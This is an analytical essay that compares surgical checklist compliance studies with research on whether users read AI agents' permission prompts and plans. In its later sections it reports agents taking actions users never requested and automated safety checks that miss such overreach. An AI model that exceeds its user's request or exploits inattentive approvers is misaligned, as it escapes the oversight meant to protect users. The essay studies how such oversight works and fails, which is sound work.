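According to the patient notes at one Australian hospital, staff complied with the surgical checklist in 100% of operations. When Brown, Bermingham and colleagues watched operations there, they found compliance of 3.5% (*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, 2021).

Teams can complete most of the checklist and still produce such a low figure. Suppose a list has 20 items and a team completes each one 90% of the time. If the omissions are independent, the team completes all 20 in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of operations. Compliance would therefore be about 12% if measured by fully completed checklists, but 90% if measured by individual items.

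Strict standards produce very low figures elsewhere too. In ten South Carolina hospitals, staff observed 207 procedures between 2011 and 2013 and saw teams carry out the checklist as intended in only 3% of them, according to *Relationship between operating room teamwork, contextual factors, and safety checklist* (2016). Yet deaths fell by 22% in the South Carolina hospitals that finished a checklist programme. If the ten hospitals were typical of that group, either carrying out the checklist as intended did not cause the fall or the teams improved later.

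Studies that count single items find a smaller gap, but still a large one. In *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (2017), Giles, Munn and colleagues compared records with direct observation at 11 hospitals. The records showed 86% of the checklist as complete, while observers saw teams complete 27%. In *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy, Senter and Hawkins found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital, and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

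The gap between reported and actual compliance is sometimes smaller. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a US hospital that had reported 97.6% compliance, while audio recordings showed that teams had precisely followed the checklist in 73.6% of operations.

### What video showed in Copenhagen

Video allows the closest comparison because researchers can replay an operation and check each item against that operation's record. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, analysed 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room. The room's recording system had been in use for nearly a year, so staff had had time to get used to the cameras. The circulating nurse ticked the items on a computer, and the researchers counted an item as done if somebody said it aloud at the right stage.

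The teams held a time-out before every incision, but video showed that they completed only 47% of the items. Nurses recorded 89% as complete.

| Time-out item | Recorded as done | Said aloud on video |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | 100% | 100% |
| Surgical site | 100% | 76% |
| Critical events the surgeon expects | 91% | 69% |
| Critical events the anaesthetist expects | 89% | 22% |
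| Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Patient's position | 96% | 0% |
| Sterile surgical field | 89% | 0% |

The 47% fairly measures what teams said but understates what they did. Staff sometimes discussed the patient's position before the anaesthetic, which the researchers did not count. Staff also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to count towards the final check. For a physical task like this, a tick may be more accurate than the video score. This does not apply to an item meant only to inform the team, because if the anaesthetist says nothing about the risks, the surgeon does not learn of them, whatever the nurse records.

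Some of the records were false. Nurses recorded the final part of the checklist as done in 42 operations, but the teams did it in only 36. In the other direction, staff confirmed the patient's identity on arrival in all 45 operations, but nurses recorded it in only 39. The records were therefore unreliable even where nobody had a reason to exaggerate.

A larger video study found almost the same gap. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, examined 212 operations on blood vessels at a Belgian hospital. Teams reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items on average, but the video showed that they completed 46.8%. In about one operation in eight, they didn't start a time-out. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start or complete one.

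The table below gives the comparisons. Each row measures something different, so the gap within a row is more meaningful than the differences between rows.

| Study | What was counted | Recorded | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Compliance with the checklist | 100% | 3.5% |
| Giles and colleagues | Parts of the checklist completed | 86% | 27% |
| Møller and colleagues | Items completed, whole checklist | 89% | 47% |
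| Rennie and colleagues | Items completed, time-out only | 95.5% | 46.8% |
| US hospital with audio recordings | Compliance recorded, precise execution observed | 97.6% | 73.6% |

### Teams rarely skip the patient and the procedure

Confirming the patient and the procedure are the checklist items most like confirming an AI agent's goal, and surgical teams skip them least often. Giles and colleagues saw teams confirm the patient in 99% of operations and the procedure in 97%, although they completed only about a quarter of the checklist overall. In Copenhagen, both figures were 100%. The patient's name was the only item for which Rennie and colleagues found no significant gap between the record and the video. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 13 compliance studies, also reported rates above 90% for confirming the patient and procedure.

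Confirmation of the site is less reliable. The Copenhagen teams said the site aloud in 76% of time-outs, although nurses recorded it every time. This may matter less in gynaecology than in limb surgery, because many gynaecological operations are on organs that have no left or right. But the habit of naming only the procedure, such as "hysterectomy", could be dangerous in an operation on one ovary.

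A drop in the number of time-out items does not by itself explain why wrong plans get through. The greater worry is that teams say the patient's name and the procedure without checking them against anything. Observers can't see whether anyone is making that comparison, but they can see whether people have stopped other work and are taking part.

In Copenhagen, an average of 77% of the people in the room paused for the time-out. The others were doing things like opening instruments, putting on gloves, using a phone or talking. A typical time-out had six people in the room and lasted about 42 seconds. If each of the six paused 77% of the time, independently of the rest, all six would pause in only about 21% of time-outs.

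Attention to the time-out varies widely between hospitals. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports observations of 294 operations in five UK hospitals. Teams attempted a time-out in 87% of the operations. Of those time-outs, 55% covered all the information and 73% had active participation. Active participation ranged from 15% at one hospital to 93% at another. How often teams attempted a time-out also differed greatly between hospitals but not between surgical specialties, which suggests that the hospital's habits matter more than the kind of operation.

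Completing a time-out doesn't necessarily mean the team paid attention. Møller and colleagues found no clear link between the share of people who paused and the share of items completed. Each additional percentage point of people pausing went with an extra 0.2 points of items completed, which could be due to chance. The study covered only 45 operations and could have missed a moderate link, but the result is a reason not to use completion as a measure of attention.

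At the hospital in *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process*, somebody was still comparing what they heard with what they knew in at least some operations. About 7% of time-outs were interrupted, most often because somebody wanted to verify information about the patient. Teams stopped ten time-outs because of a safety concern.

### Why nurses ticked the boxes early

The best account of how false records arise is *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), a study at a large teaching hospital in Ontario. The researchers observed 51 operations between 2017 and 2019, spending 185 hours in the operating rooms. They also questioned 12 nurses on the spot, interviewed people who had designed or introduced the checklist, and surveyed operating room staff twice.

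During one operation, a researcher asked a nurse about the checklist, and she opened the form on her screen. She had already ticked every box, although the anaesthetist was still putting the patient to sleep. She explained that the team "always" ran the checklist, that she did not want to be disciplined, and that the hospital had a 100% target for completing charts. Nurses agreed that teams never held the debriefing at the end of an operation, yet its boxes were ticked on every form they showed the researchers.

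The province's reporting rules and the hospital's software both pushed nurses towards this. The province required the hospital to report the percentage of operations in which teams used the checklist, and considered that figure in funding decisions, but nobody audited it. The software put all three parts of the checklist on one form. To record the debriefing honestly, a nurse had to return to that form at the busiest point of the operation, perhaps hours after a colleague had filled in the rest.

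Leaving a box empty caused more trouble than ticking it falsely. The software flagged the gap, and a nurse could receive an error report up to three weeks later, when she no longer remembered the operation. The report sometimes went to a nurse who had not been in the room for that step. The nurses could in principle answer "no", but most did not see that as a realistic option. One described the task as "really only about having the boxes checked".

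The nurses also had little power over what they were recording. The hospital required them to certify that the checklist had taken place, but surgeons generally led it, and some were rude to nurses who questioned them. Facey and colleagues never saw a surgeon pause to make sure the nurse could keep track of the checklist.

That study covered one hospital and was not designed to measure how common the practice is elsewhere. But Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) reported similar problems across Ontario in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. They interviewed 29 nurses, 13 surgeons and nine anaesthetists from hospitals of different sizes, and concluded that teams reviewed the checklist inconsistently and that staff often wrongly documented it as complete.

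Many surgical teams in Ontario probably did much less of the checklist than their hospitals reported. The province's death rate barely changed, but that is better evidence about the effect of requiring a checklist than about the effect of carrying one out properly.

An AI agent's approval step is less prone to this kind of false record, because software can log the approval when the user clicks, and nobody has to certify it afterwards. But the log wouldn't show whether the user had read the plan.

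### How a check becomes a ritual

The check itself can become a ritual even where every record is accurate. *The ritualisation of the surgical safety checklist* (2024), by the same researchers, describes two rituals at the Ontario hospital. Teams improvised their own versions of the checklist in the operating room, and staff then made up for the irregularities with a scripted ritual of verification. The researchers call the link between this second ritual and patient safety "causally opaque", meaning that nobody could readily see how performing it would prevent harm.

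A time-out can start turning into box-ticking when a regulator or manager asks for proof of completion, because staff then have a reason to complete the form whether or not they find the check useful. Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013) spent 112 hours observing two UK hospitals and one African hospital for *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*. Many staff saw value in the checklist, but the researchers found some resentment in every setting. So the check can become box-ticking even when some staff value it.

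Duplication probably contributes too. By the time-out, staff should already have confirmed the same details at least once. Repetition gives the team another chance to find a mistake, but people also learn that somebody has usually checked already. In the drug-checking trial, for example, nurses found fewer errors when they knew a second nurse would follow them.

The people who hold time-outs also rarely see them help. Suppose a surgeon performs 400 operations a year for 30 years, or 12,000 in all. If one operation in 100,000 goes ahead on the wrong patient or site, the surgeon has about an 11% chance of ever being involved in such an error. Near misses are more common, so most surgeons will probably see a time-out or an earlier check prevent an error. But their habits form over thousands of time-outs that prevent nothing.

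The checklist makes this problem worse by mixing two kinds of item. Some remind staff to do something, such as give antibiotics, and others are meant to start a conversation. A tick can show that a nurse gave a drug, but it is weak evidence that the team discussed the risks. A viewpoint in the BMJ, quoted in Physician-Patient Alliance for Health & Safety's *Safety Checklists Hold Potential But Healthcare Industry Needs to Reexamine Fundamentals* (2016), suggests that this mixture may help explain why checklists have had varied results. It also warns that high compliance does not guarantee that a team does the task well.

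Facey and colleagues recommend cutting the list to critical items, limiting each item to one action, and deciding whether the list is meant to aid memory or prompt communication. They would also end the requirement that hospitals chart and report compliance. This would remove the reason for false ticks, but a hospital that dropped the record without replacing it would know even less about what its teams do. Occasional observation would be a better measure than the compliance record, since observers can record how a team behaves.

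We don't know how many more errors teams miss once the time-out becomes a ritual. The interviews and observations make a convincing case that teams can come to complete the checklist without making surgery safer, but they don't show how many errors a team catches when the checklist is new or several years later. The 54% from Mainz is a single measurement, so it can't show whether those teams had become less attentive or had always missed as many errors.

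### Does use of the checklist fade over time?

Some teams in a hospital can stop using a checklist even if the teams that still use it remain attentive. The clearest monthly figures come from a hospital in Ethiopia that trained its staff and introduced the WHO checklist in April 2012. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* compares the number of checklists found with the number of operations under general anaesthetic.

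| 2012 | Operations | Dated checklists found | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 46 | 41 | 89% |
| June | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| July | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| August | 45 | 24 | 53% |
| September | 33 | 8 | 24% |
| October | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| November | 38 | 7 | 18% |

Checklist use probably did fall, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The monthly figures could exaggerate it because they leave out 46 checklists that the hospital found without a date. If all 46 came from September to November, which is an extreme assumption, staff would have filled in a checklist for 71% of the operations in those months instead of 28%, still below May's 89%.

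The forms that staff did fill in were also less often complete as the year went on. From April to July, 24 of the 87 dated checklists (28%) had an entry for every item, compared with 10 of the 54 (19%) from August to November. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, and the forms can't show whether teams were paying less attention.

A more recent paper, *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital*, reports a similar decline, from 42.5% compliance during an improvement programme to 29.4% afterwards. The decline fits staff's earlier worry about losing momentum without follow-up, but the paper draws no conclusion about the cause because other changes at the hospital could have been responsible.

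Few studies follow hospitals for long. *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*, a review of how hospitals introduced their checklists, found too little data on compliance over time to judge what makes a checklist last. Most of the observational studies look at a single point in time, so they can show that a hospital performs badly but not that it once performed better.

The best evidence on how a checklist fares after several years comes from Auckland, where one hospital had taken part in the eight-hospital study. Hannam, Glass and colleagues later observed 100 operations at that hospital and 100 at a similar one nearby (*A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, 2013). Teams at the original study hospital still held a time-out in 99% of operations, compared with 48% at the neighbouring hospital.

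But surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses were all engaged in only 15% of the time-outs at the original hospital. Teams at the neighbouring hospital held fewer time-outs, but theirs more often involved more than one profession. These figures show that a hospital can keep holding time-outs for years while most of the team takes little part, and that tracking only whether time-outs happen would miss the problem. They don't prove that engagement declined, because nobody had measured it in Auckland when the checklist was new.

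### Giving each profession a part

Nurses led the whole checklist at the original Auckland study hospital, while anaesthetists, surgeons and nurses shared the task at the neighbouring one. The original hospital then replaced the paper form with a list on the operating room wall, and asked anaesthetists to lead the first part, surgeons the time-out and nurses the last part.

Ong, Devcich and colleagues observed 111 operations two months after the change (*A ‘paperless’ wall-mounted surgical safety checklist with migrated leadership can improve compliance*). All three professions were engaged in 92% of time-outs, up from 15% before the change. Teams completed 93% of relevant items, up from 84%. They also carried out the final part of the checklist in 84% of operations, up from 22%, though all three professions were engaged in only 25% of those final checks.

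The rise from 15% to 92% is too large to be due to chance. But the hospital introduced the wall list and the new leaders together, so it is harder to tell which part of the change was responsible. Everyone can see and follow a wall list, and with no form to tick, nobody can mistake filling one in for doing the check. The comparison with the neighbouring hospital suggests that shared leadership mattered. Staff also knew that the system was new, and two months is too short to tell whether the effect would outlast the novelty.

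*Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist*, an observational study of 860 operations at five Chinese hospitals, supports the point about leadership. Teams were less likely to complete the surgeon's items in the time-out when a nurse led it. A nurse may have to persuade the surgeon to answer, while a surgeon who is leading has to speak anyway.

But having a surgeon lead is not enough. In Copenhagen, a gynaecologist read out 96% of the time-outs, but the anaesthetist's expected problems came up in only 22% and the introductions in 7%. Auckland made a broader change by giving each profession responsibility for part of the checklist. This resembles the Mainz proposal to give everyone an active role, and is the closest thing to evidence for that proposal.

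Moving the checklist onto a screen does not seem to produce the same benefit. The Belgian teams used a paper form in 70 operations and an electronic one in 142. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) notes that teams completed fewer items with the electronic version, and that communication, attitude and engagement did not differ significantly between the two. A better display may help teams that forget items, but it is unlikely to make inattentive people listen.

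### Parents, coaching and inspection

A patient's family can also make a check harder to skip. In *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged* (2018), Anderson, Tsao and colleagues observed 484 checks that staff carried out before anaesthetising a child. They looked at six items that a parent would know: the child's identity, the procedure, the mark on the site, weight, allergies and when the child had last eaten. Staff typically covered five of these with a parent present and two without.

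This happened in the check before the anaesthetic, since parents are not normally present for the time-out. The study also compared different children and was not an experiment, so a parent may have been absent for reasons that also made the check more rushed. It found an even larger difference between engaged and unengaged parents, but the observers judged engagement partly by how well parents understood the items. Parents could hardly show they understood an item staff had never raised, so some of that difference comes from the definition of engagement.

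Even so, the result makes sense. A parent knows the child, has a strong reason to care about the answers, and is visibly there to hear the questions. An AI agent's user is in a similar position. But the parents' presence made staff ask more questions, and software can be made to ask every time. The study did not test whether parents noticed wrong details, which would matter most for an agent.

Coaching and feedback can produce large gains where performance is very poor. After finding 3.5% compliance, Brown and colleagues replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, trained staff from all the professions, coached particular teams and changed the process in response to their comments. They audited operations five times in all, and compliance reached 63%, so more than a third of the checks still fell short of the standard. Because the hospital made all these changes in one project,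 it is impossible to tell how much the coaching contributed.

Two teaching hospitals in Singapore redesigned the surgical checklist and introduced it again, and researchers compared 161 operations at the start with 91 at the end, Physician's Weekly reports. *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* found that teams completed more items and followed the checklist more faithfully afterwards. An exploratory analysis also suggested fewer serious complications.

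Feedback works best if it comes from someone other than the team. In New Zealand, *Improving the quality of administration of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (2018) found that operating room staff could tell good performances from bad ones but scored themselves more generously than outside observers did. But outside observers cost money. In a Swiss project, described in *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance* (Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues, 2022), colleagues observed one another and gave feedback immediately. The project mainly tested whether hospitals could run such a scheme and whether staff would accept it.

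Inspection with penalties can also raise completion. One of the five Chinese hospitals had inspectors who moved between operating rooms and could impose sanctions, and its compliance was close to 100%. But people seem to improve whatever the inspector looks at. The Chinese inspectors could see the teams. The Ontario hospital also threatened discipline, but its managers looked at the form, so nurses made sure it was complete.

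### Did the gains last, and did teams catch more errors?

The longest follow-up of an improvement comes from a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. *Quality improvement strategy to enhance compliance* reports that the hospital adapted the checklist to its own routines, discussed the evidence with surgeons, and gave nurses training and more authority. Compliance with the time-out had been 26%, and it varied between 60% and 90% during 26 months of monitoring after the change. The hospital kept much of its gain, but the monitoring itself may have helped to sustain it.

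Together with the decline in Tunisia after the programme there ended, this suggests that improvement needs continuing attention from managers. Two hospitals in different countries aren't enough to establish that, but a few weeks of training seems unlikely to permanently change how people do a task they repeat several times a day.

None of these projects measured whether teams caught more errors. Most compared behaviour before and after a change at the same hospital, without a comparison hospital, and counted checklist items, participation or both. Better behaviour is a reasonable aim, because a team can't catch an error that nobody reads out, but it can't be used to predict how many errors the team will notice.

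Teams would still miss many wrong sites even if they completed every check. A team that confirmed the surgical site as often as in Copenhagen (76%) and challenged wrong sites as often as in Mainz (60%) would catch about 46% of them. Reading out the site every time would raise this to 60%. People would have to notice more of what they hear to catch more than that.

Planted errors would show directly whether a redesign helps people notice. Suppose that a hospital starts with Mainz's detection rate of 54% and hopes that shared leadership will raise it to 75%. With the same power and false-alarm risk as in the calculation for wrong-site surgery, the number of planted errors needed in each period is approximately:

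n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.54 × 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.25] ÷ (0.75 − 0.54)²

This comes to about 78 before the change and 78 after it. At the rate the Mainz surgeons planted errors, one department would need about 21 months, and two or three departments could finish within a year. Nobody appears to have done this. Auckland's 92% engagement is therefore the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to reverse box-ticking, but we still don't know whether those teams would have caught more wrong names or wrong sides than the teams in Mainz.

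Developers of AI agents could make the same mistake by judging a confirmation step by how often users complete it. A user worn down by many requests may approve every plan within seconds and still have a perfect completion rate.

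## Do people read what an AI agent asks them to approve?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People evidently respond to a plan quite differently from a request to run one command. Neither figure shows how many mistakes users let through, because approving a harmless command is the right answer even if the user didn't read it. To measure that, researchers have to plant a mistake, as the surgeons in Mainz did.

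### A dangerous command shown to 1,053 testers

For the largest such experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional software testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so the dangerous command did not run.

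The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). Surgical teams had challenged 54% of planted errors. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automated check that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89%. The table combines the testers' decisions with the check's. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where tester and check disagreed, and the other cells are calculated from those.

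| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. The testers and the software tended to miss the same errors, as two nurses checking the same drug do, so a human approver would have added little as a second check.

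The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is close to that of Claude Code's ordinary users, who refuse about 3% of all prompts, most of them presumably harmless.

The size of this decline is less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of testers in each group or say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random time. If the timing wasn't random, some of the decline could come from differences between testers, since people who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

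### How far the result applies

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped a test machine, so they may have read less carefully than developers whose own files are at risk. But the testers also knew that someone was judging their work, which should have made them more careful, and developers are often in a hurry. It isn't clear which way the setting biased the result.

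Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the analysis covered only flagged sessions.

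Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so the comparison between people and software deserves scrutiny. A high detection rate alone is not enough, since a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic reported that the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, so it probably didn't reach the 89% detection rate by blocking indiscriminately.

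But the same article reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model behind the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the checking model misread this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

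For confirmation of intent, the most important limit is that testers faced a dangerous command, not a misread goal. They had to understand what a line of code would do in order to refuse it, whereas a user checking a goal has to compare a plain-language description with what they wanted. That could be easier, because users know their own wishes, or harder, because a misread goal often looks harmless. The 13.6% is strong evidence that people stop reading when an agent sends them a long series of technical requests, but it does not estimate how many misread goals users would catch.

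### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from being asked to approve many things, is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on computer security. Few phone users paid attention to the permissions an app requested or understood them, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. How well browser warnings worked depended on their design, so fatigue is not inevitable.

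Agents have brought the problem back on a larger scale. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems ask users to approve actions as they work, and that one coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people spent a median of 16 seconds on each ordinary prompt. At that speed, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on them, nearly all of it on harmless commands. Approving without reading can therefore be a sensible habit for most prompts, but it also lets the rare harmful command through.

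Many users remove the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule to approve some commands automatically. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Switching off the prompts is risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, lists automatic approval as a contributing factor in 80 of them. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. The analysis covers only failures, so it doesn't show how risky automatic approval is.

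Repeated approval is also a poor guide to what users want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that people may keep approving because they are tired or short of time, and that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a sign of a lasting preference.

### People refuse more when faults are common

In two smaller experiments, people caught far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant for a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass at the airport. This overreach resembles a misread goal more than a dangerous command does, because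 the supervisor had to compare each action with the request.

The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94% of the requested ones. They took about eight seconds over each decision. Some of their approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. They blocked 68% of the unrequested actions other than the phone call.

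Another 44 participants saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight actions it classified as safe. Seven of the ten prompts were for unrequested actions, and this group blocked only 54% of those seven. The difference from 60% could be chance, but cutting the prompts by nearly half did not make people visibly more careful. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about sessions with hundreds.

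Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. Nothing in the request looked wrong. With an ordinary prompt, participants refused 45% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the technical details, the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps, they refused 68%. When it organised the same facts around a plain statement of the consequence, they refused 76%, though the gain over the log could be due to chance. Participants also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

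| Experiment | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a whole session | 14% |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Yan, after a model's filter | 7 of 10 | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 76% |

People refused a much smaller share of bad requests when those requests were very rare. The experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and kinds of mistake, so rarity may not be the whole explanation. But that explanation fits the decline among Anthropic's testers, who had seen one harmless prompt after another. Most permission prompts in everyday use are harmless, so people probably refuse a smaller share of the bad ones there than they did in these two smaller experiments.

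There may be less reason for optimism about a check of the goal. Programmers' complaints suggest that agents misread the goal in about one of every five coding sessions, often enough that users would expect mistakes. But if agents get better at understanding requests, users will have less reason to read each confirmation and may miss more of the mistakes that remain.

### Why do users reject more plans than prompts?

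Users of Claude Code reject plans 13 times as often as they reject permission prompts. The simplest explanation is that they read plans but not prompts, though the rates could differ greatly even if they read both equally well.

A plan is longer than a permission prompt, so it contains more to object to. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any single action, and a plan describes 16 actions. If the objections are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Users would therefore reject such plans at the rate Anthropic found, even if they gave each action no more attention than they give a permission prompt.

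Plans may also contain more faults. A plan depends on the agent's whole interpretation of the request, whereas many prompts are for routine steps such as running a test. Claude Code doesn't present a plan before every task, and users probably choose plan mode mostly for large or unclear jobs, where they expect to make changes. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a lower rejection rate for HULA, a programming system in which engineers have to approve a plan before the agent writes code. The engineers approved 82% of its plans. If Claude Code showed a plan before every task, its rejection rate would probably fall too.

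Timing could matter as well. Users see a plan before the work starts, when they still remember what they asked for and can easily change direction. Refusing a command halfway through a task interrupts work that seems to be going well. Plans are also rarer than prompts, so users have had less chance to get tired of them.

Checking only at the end is not a reliable substitute. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people supervised an agent that operated a computer for them. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit a technical fault, 16 ended with a wrong result. Some participants looked mainly at the final answer, and others checked only if something in it seemed unlikely.

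A rejection also doesn't mean that the agent misread the goal, since the user may have had a better idea while reading or wanted one more test. Felder and colleagues recorded what 16 developers asked for when they reviewed plans in Claude Code or Codex. Of their 54 separate requests, only seven corrected or added something the software should do. Twelve were about how the plan was presented, 11 asked for an explanation, and the rest concerned matters such as testing or technical choices. The tasks had unusually clear requirements, so misreadings may have been rarer than usual. But if users of Claude Code reject plans for similar reasons, most of the 39% has little to do with misread goals.

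The rejection rate also leaves out the wrong plans that users accepted, which nobody has counted. Two groups of users could both reject 39% of plans and still differ enormously in how many mistakes they miss:

| Invented example: 1,000 plans | Careful readers | Careless readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans | 350 | 600 |
| Wrong plans rejected | 315 | 300 |
| Good plans rejected | 75 | 90 |
| **All plans rejected** | **390** | **390** |
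| **Wrong plans accepted** | **35** | **300** |

Even so, Claude Code's users often say no when they see a plan, so whether people approve by habit depends on the kind of request. The 97% doesn't mean that a check before the task is bound to fail.

If plans have this advantage because of their timing or rarity, a one-sentence restatement of the goal could keep it, since it would come at the same point and could be just as rare. But if people reject plans mainly because a long text contains more to object to, they would reject far fewer restated goals. That need not be a loss, because many of the missing objections would be about tests and layout.

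### Do people catch the flaws in a plan?

Experiments with flawed plans are more discouraging than the 39% figure. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to use an agent for six everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time. Three of its plans were flawed and three were sound. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

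The table shows the results for the 63 participants who could neither edit the plan nor step in while the agent carried it out.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
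| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. He et al. count every "yes" to a flawed plan as misplaced trust, which is too harsh for the credit card plan, because the agent usually succeeded anyway. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust, because 89% of participants trusted it and it never worked.

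The currency plan included both transactions the user wanted, but it put them in a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it dropped one of them. To spot this, participants had to remember that rule from the tutorial. Someone who only checked whether the plan matched the request would have found nothing wrong. The experiment shows that people are poor at predicting whether a plan will work, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would notice that a plan pursues the wrong goal.

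Letting people edit the plans did not help much. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Success at the currency task rose from zero to about 12%. But participants also damaged sound plans. Success at setting the alarms fell from about 92% to 78%, and the average quality of all three sound plans fell. A confirmation step can therefore introduce mistakes as well as remove them, especially when the agent usually gets the plan right.

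He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they were well organised and looked plausible. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test whether fluent writing itself causes the misplaced trust, because nobody saw a clumsily written version of the same plan.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 214 people received five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. The researchers deliberately put an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. Participants judged these plans less accurately than the sound ones, even though they could earn a bonus for good feedback.

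Some participants first had to answer a question about what the plan assumed. In the main analysis, this group missed the fewest flaws, though it did not clearly do better than people who got no question. A statistical model in the appendix reverses the order, with an accuracy of 33% for this group and 52% for people without a question. Ghosh and colleagues may have coded right and wrong answers in reverse in one of the analyses. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is not good evidence that such questions help.

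The researchers also watched 12 other people do some of the same tasks. Four started with the plan, five went straight to the draft, and three used the plan only for reference. When an agent asks for approval before it starts, there is no draft to skip to, so users may pay more attention to the plan.

Six of the ten software professionals whom Felder and colleagues interviewed also described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another showed approval fatigue with plans too, saying that repeated confirmations had taught them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

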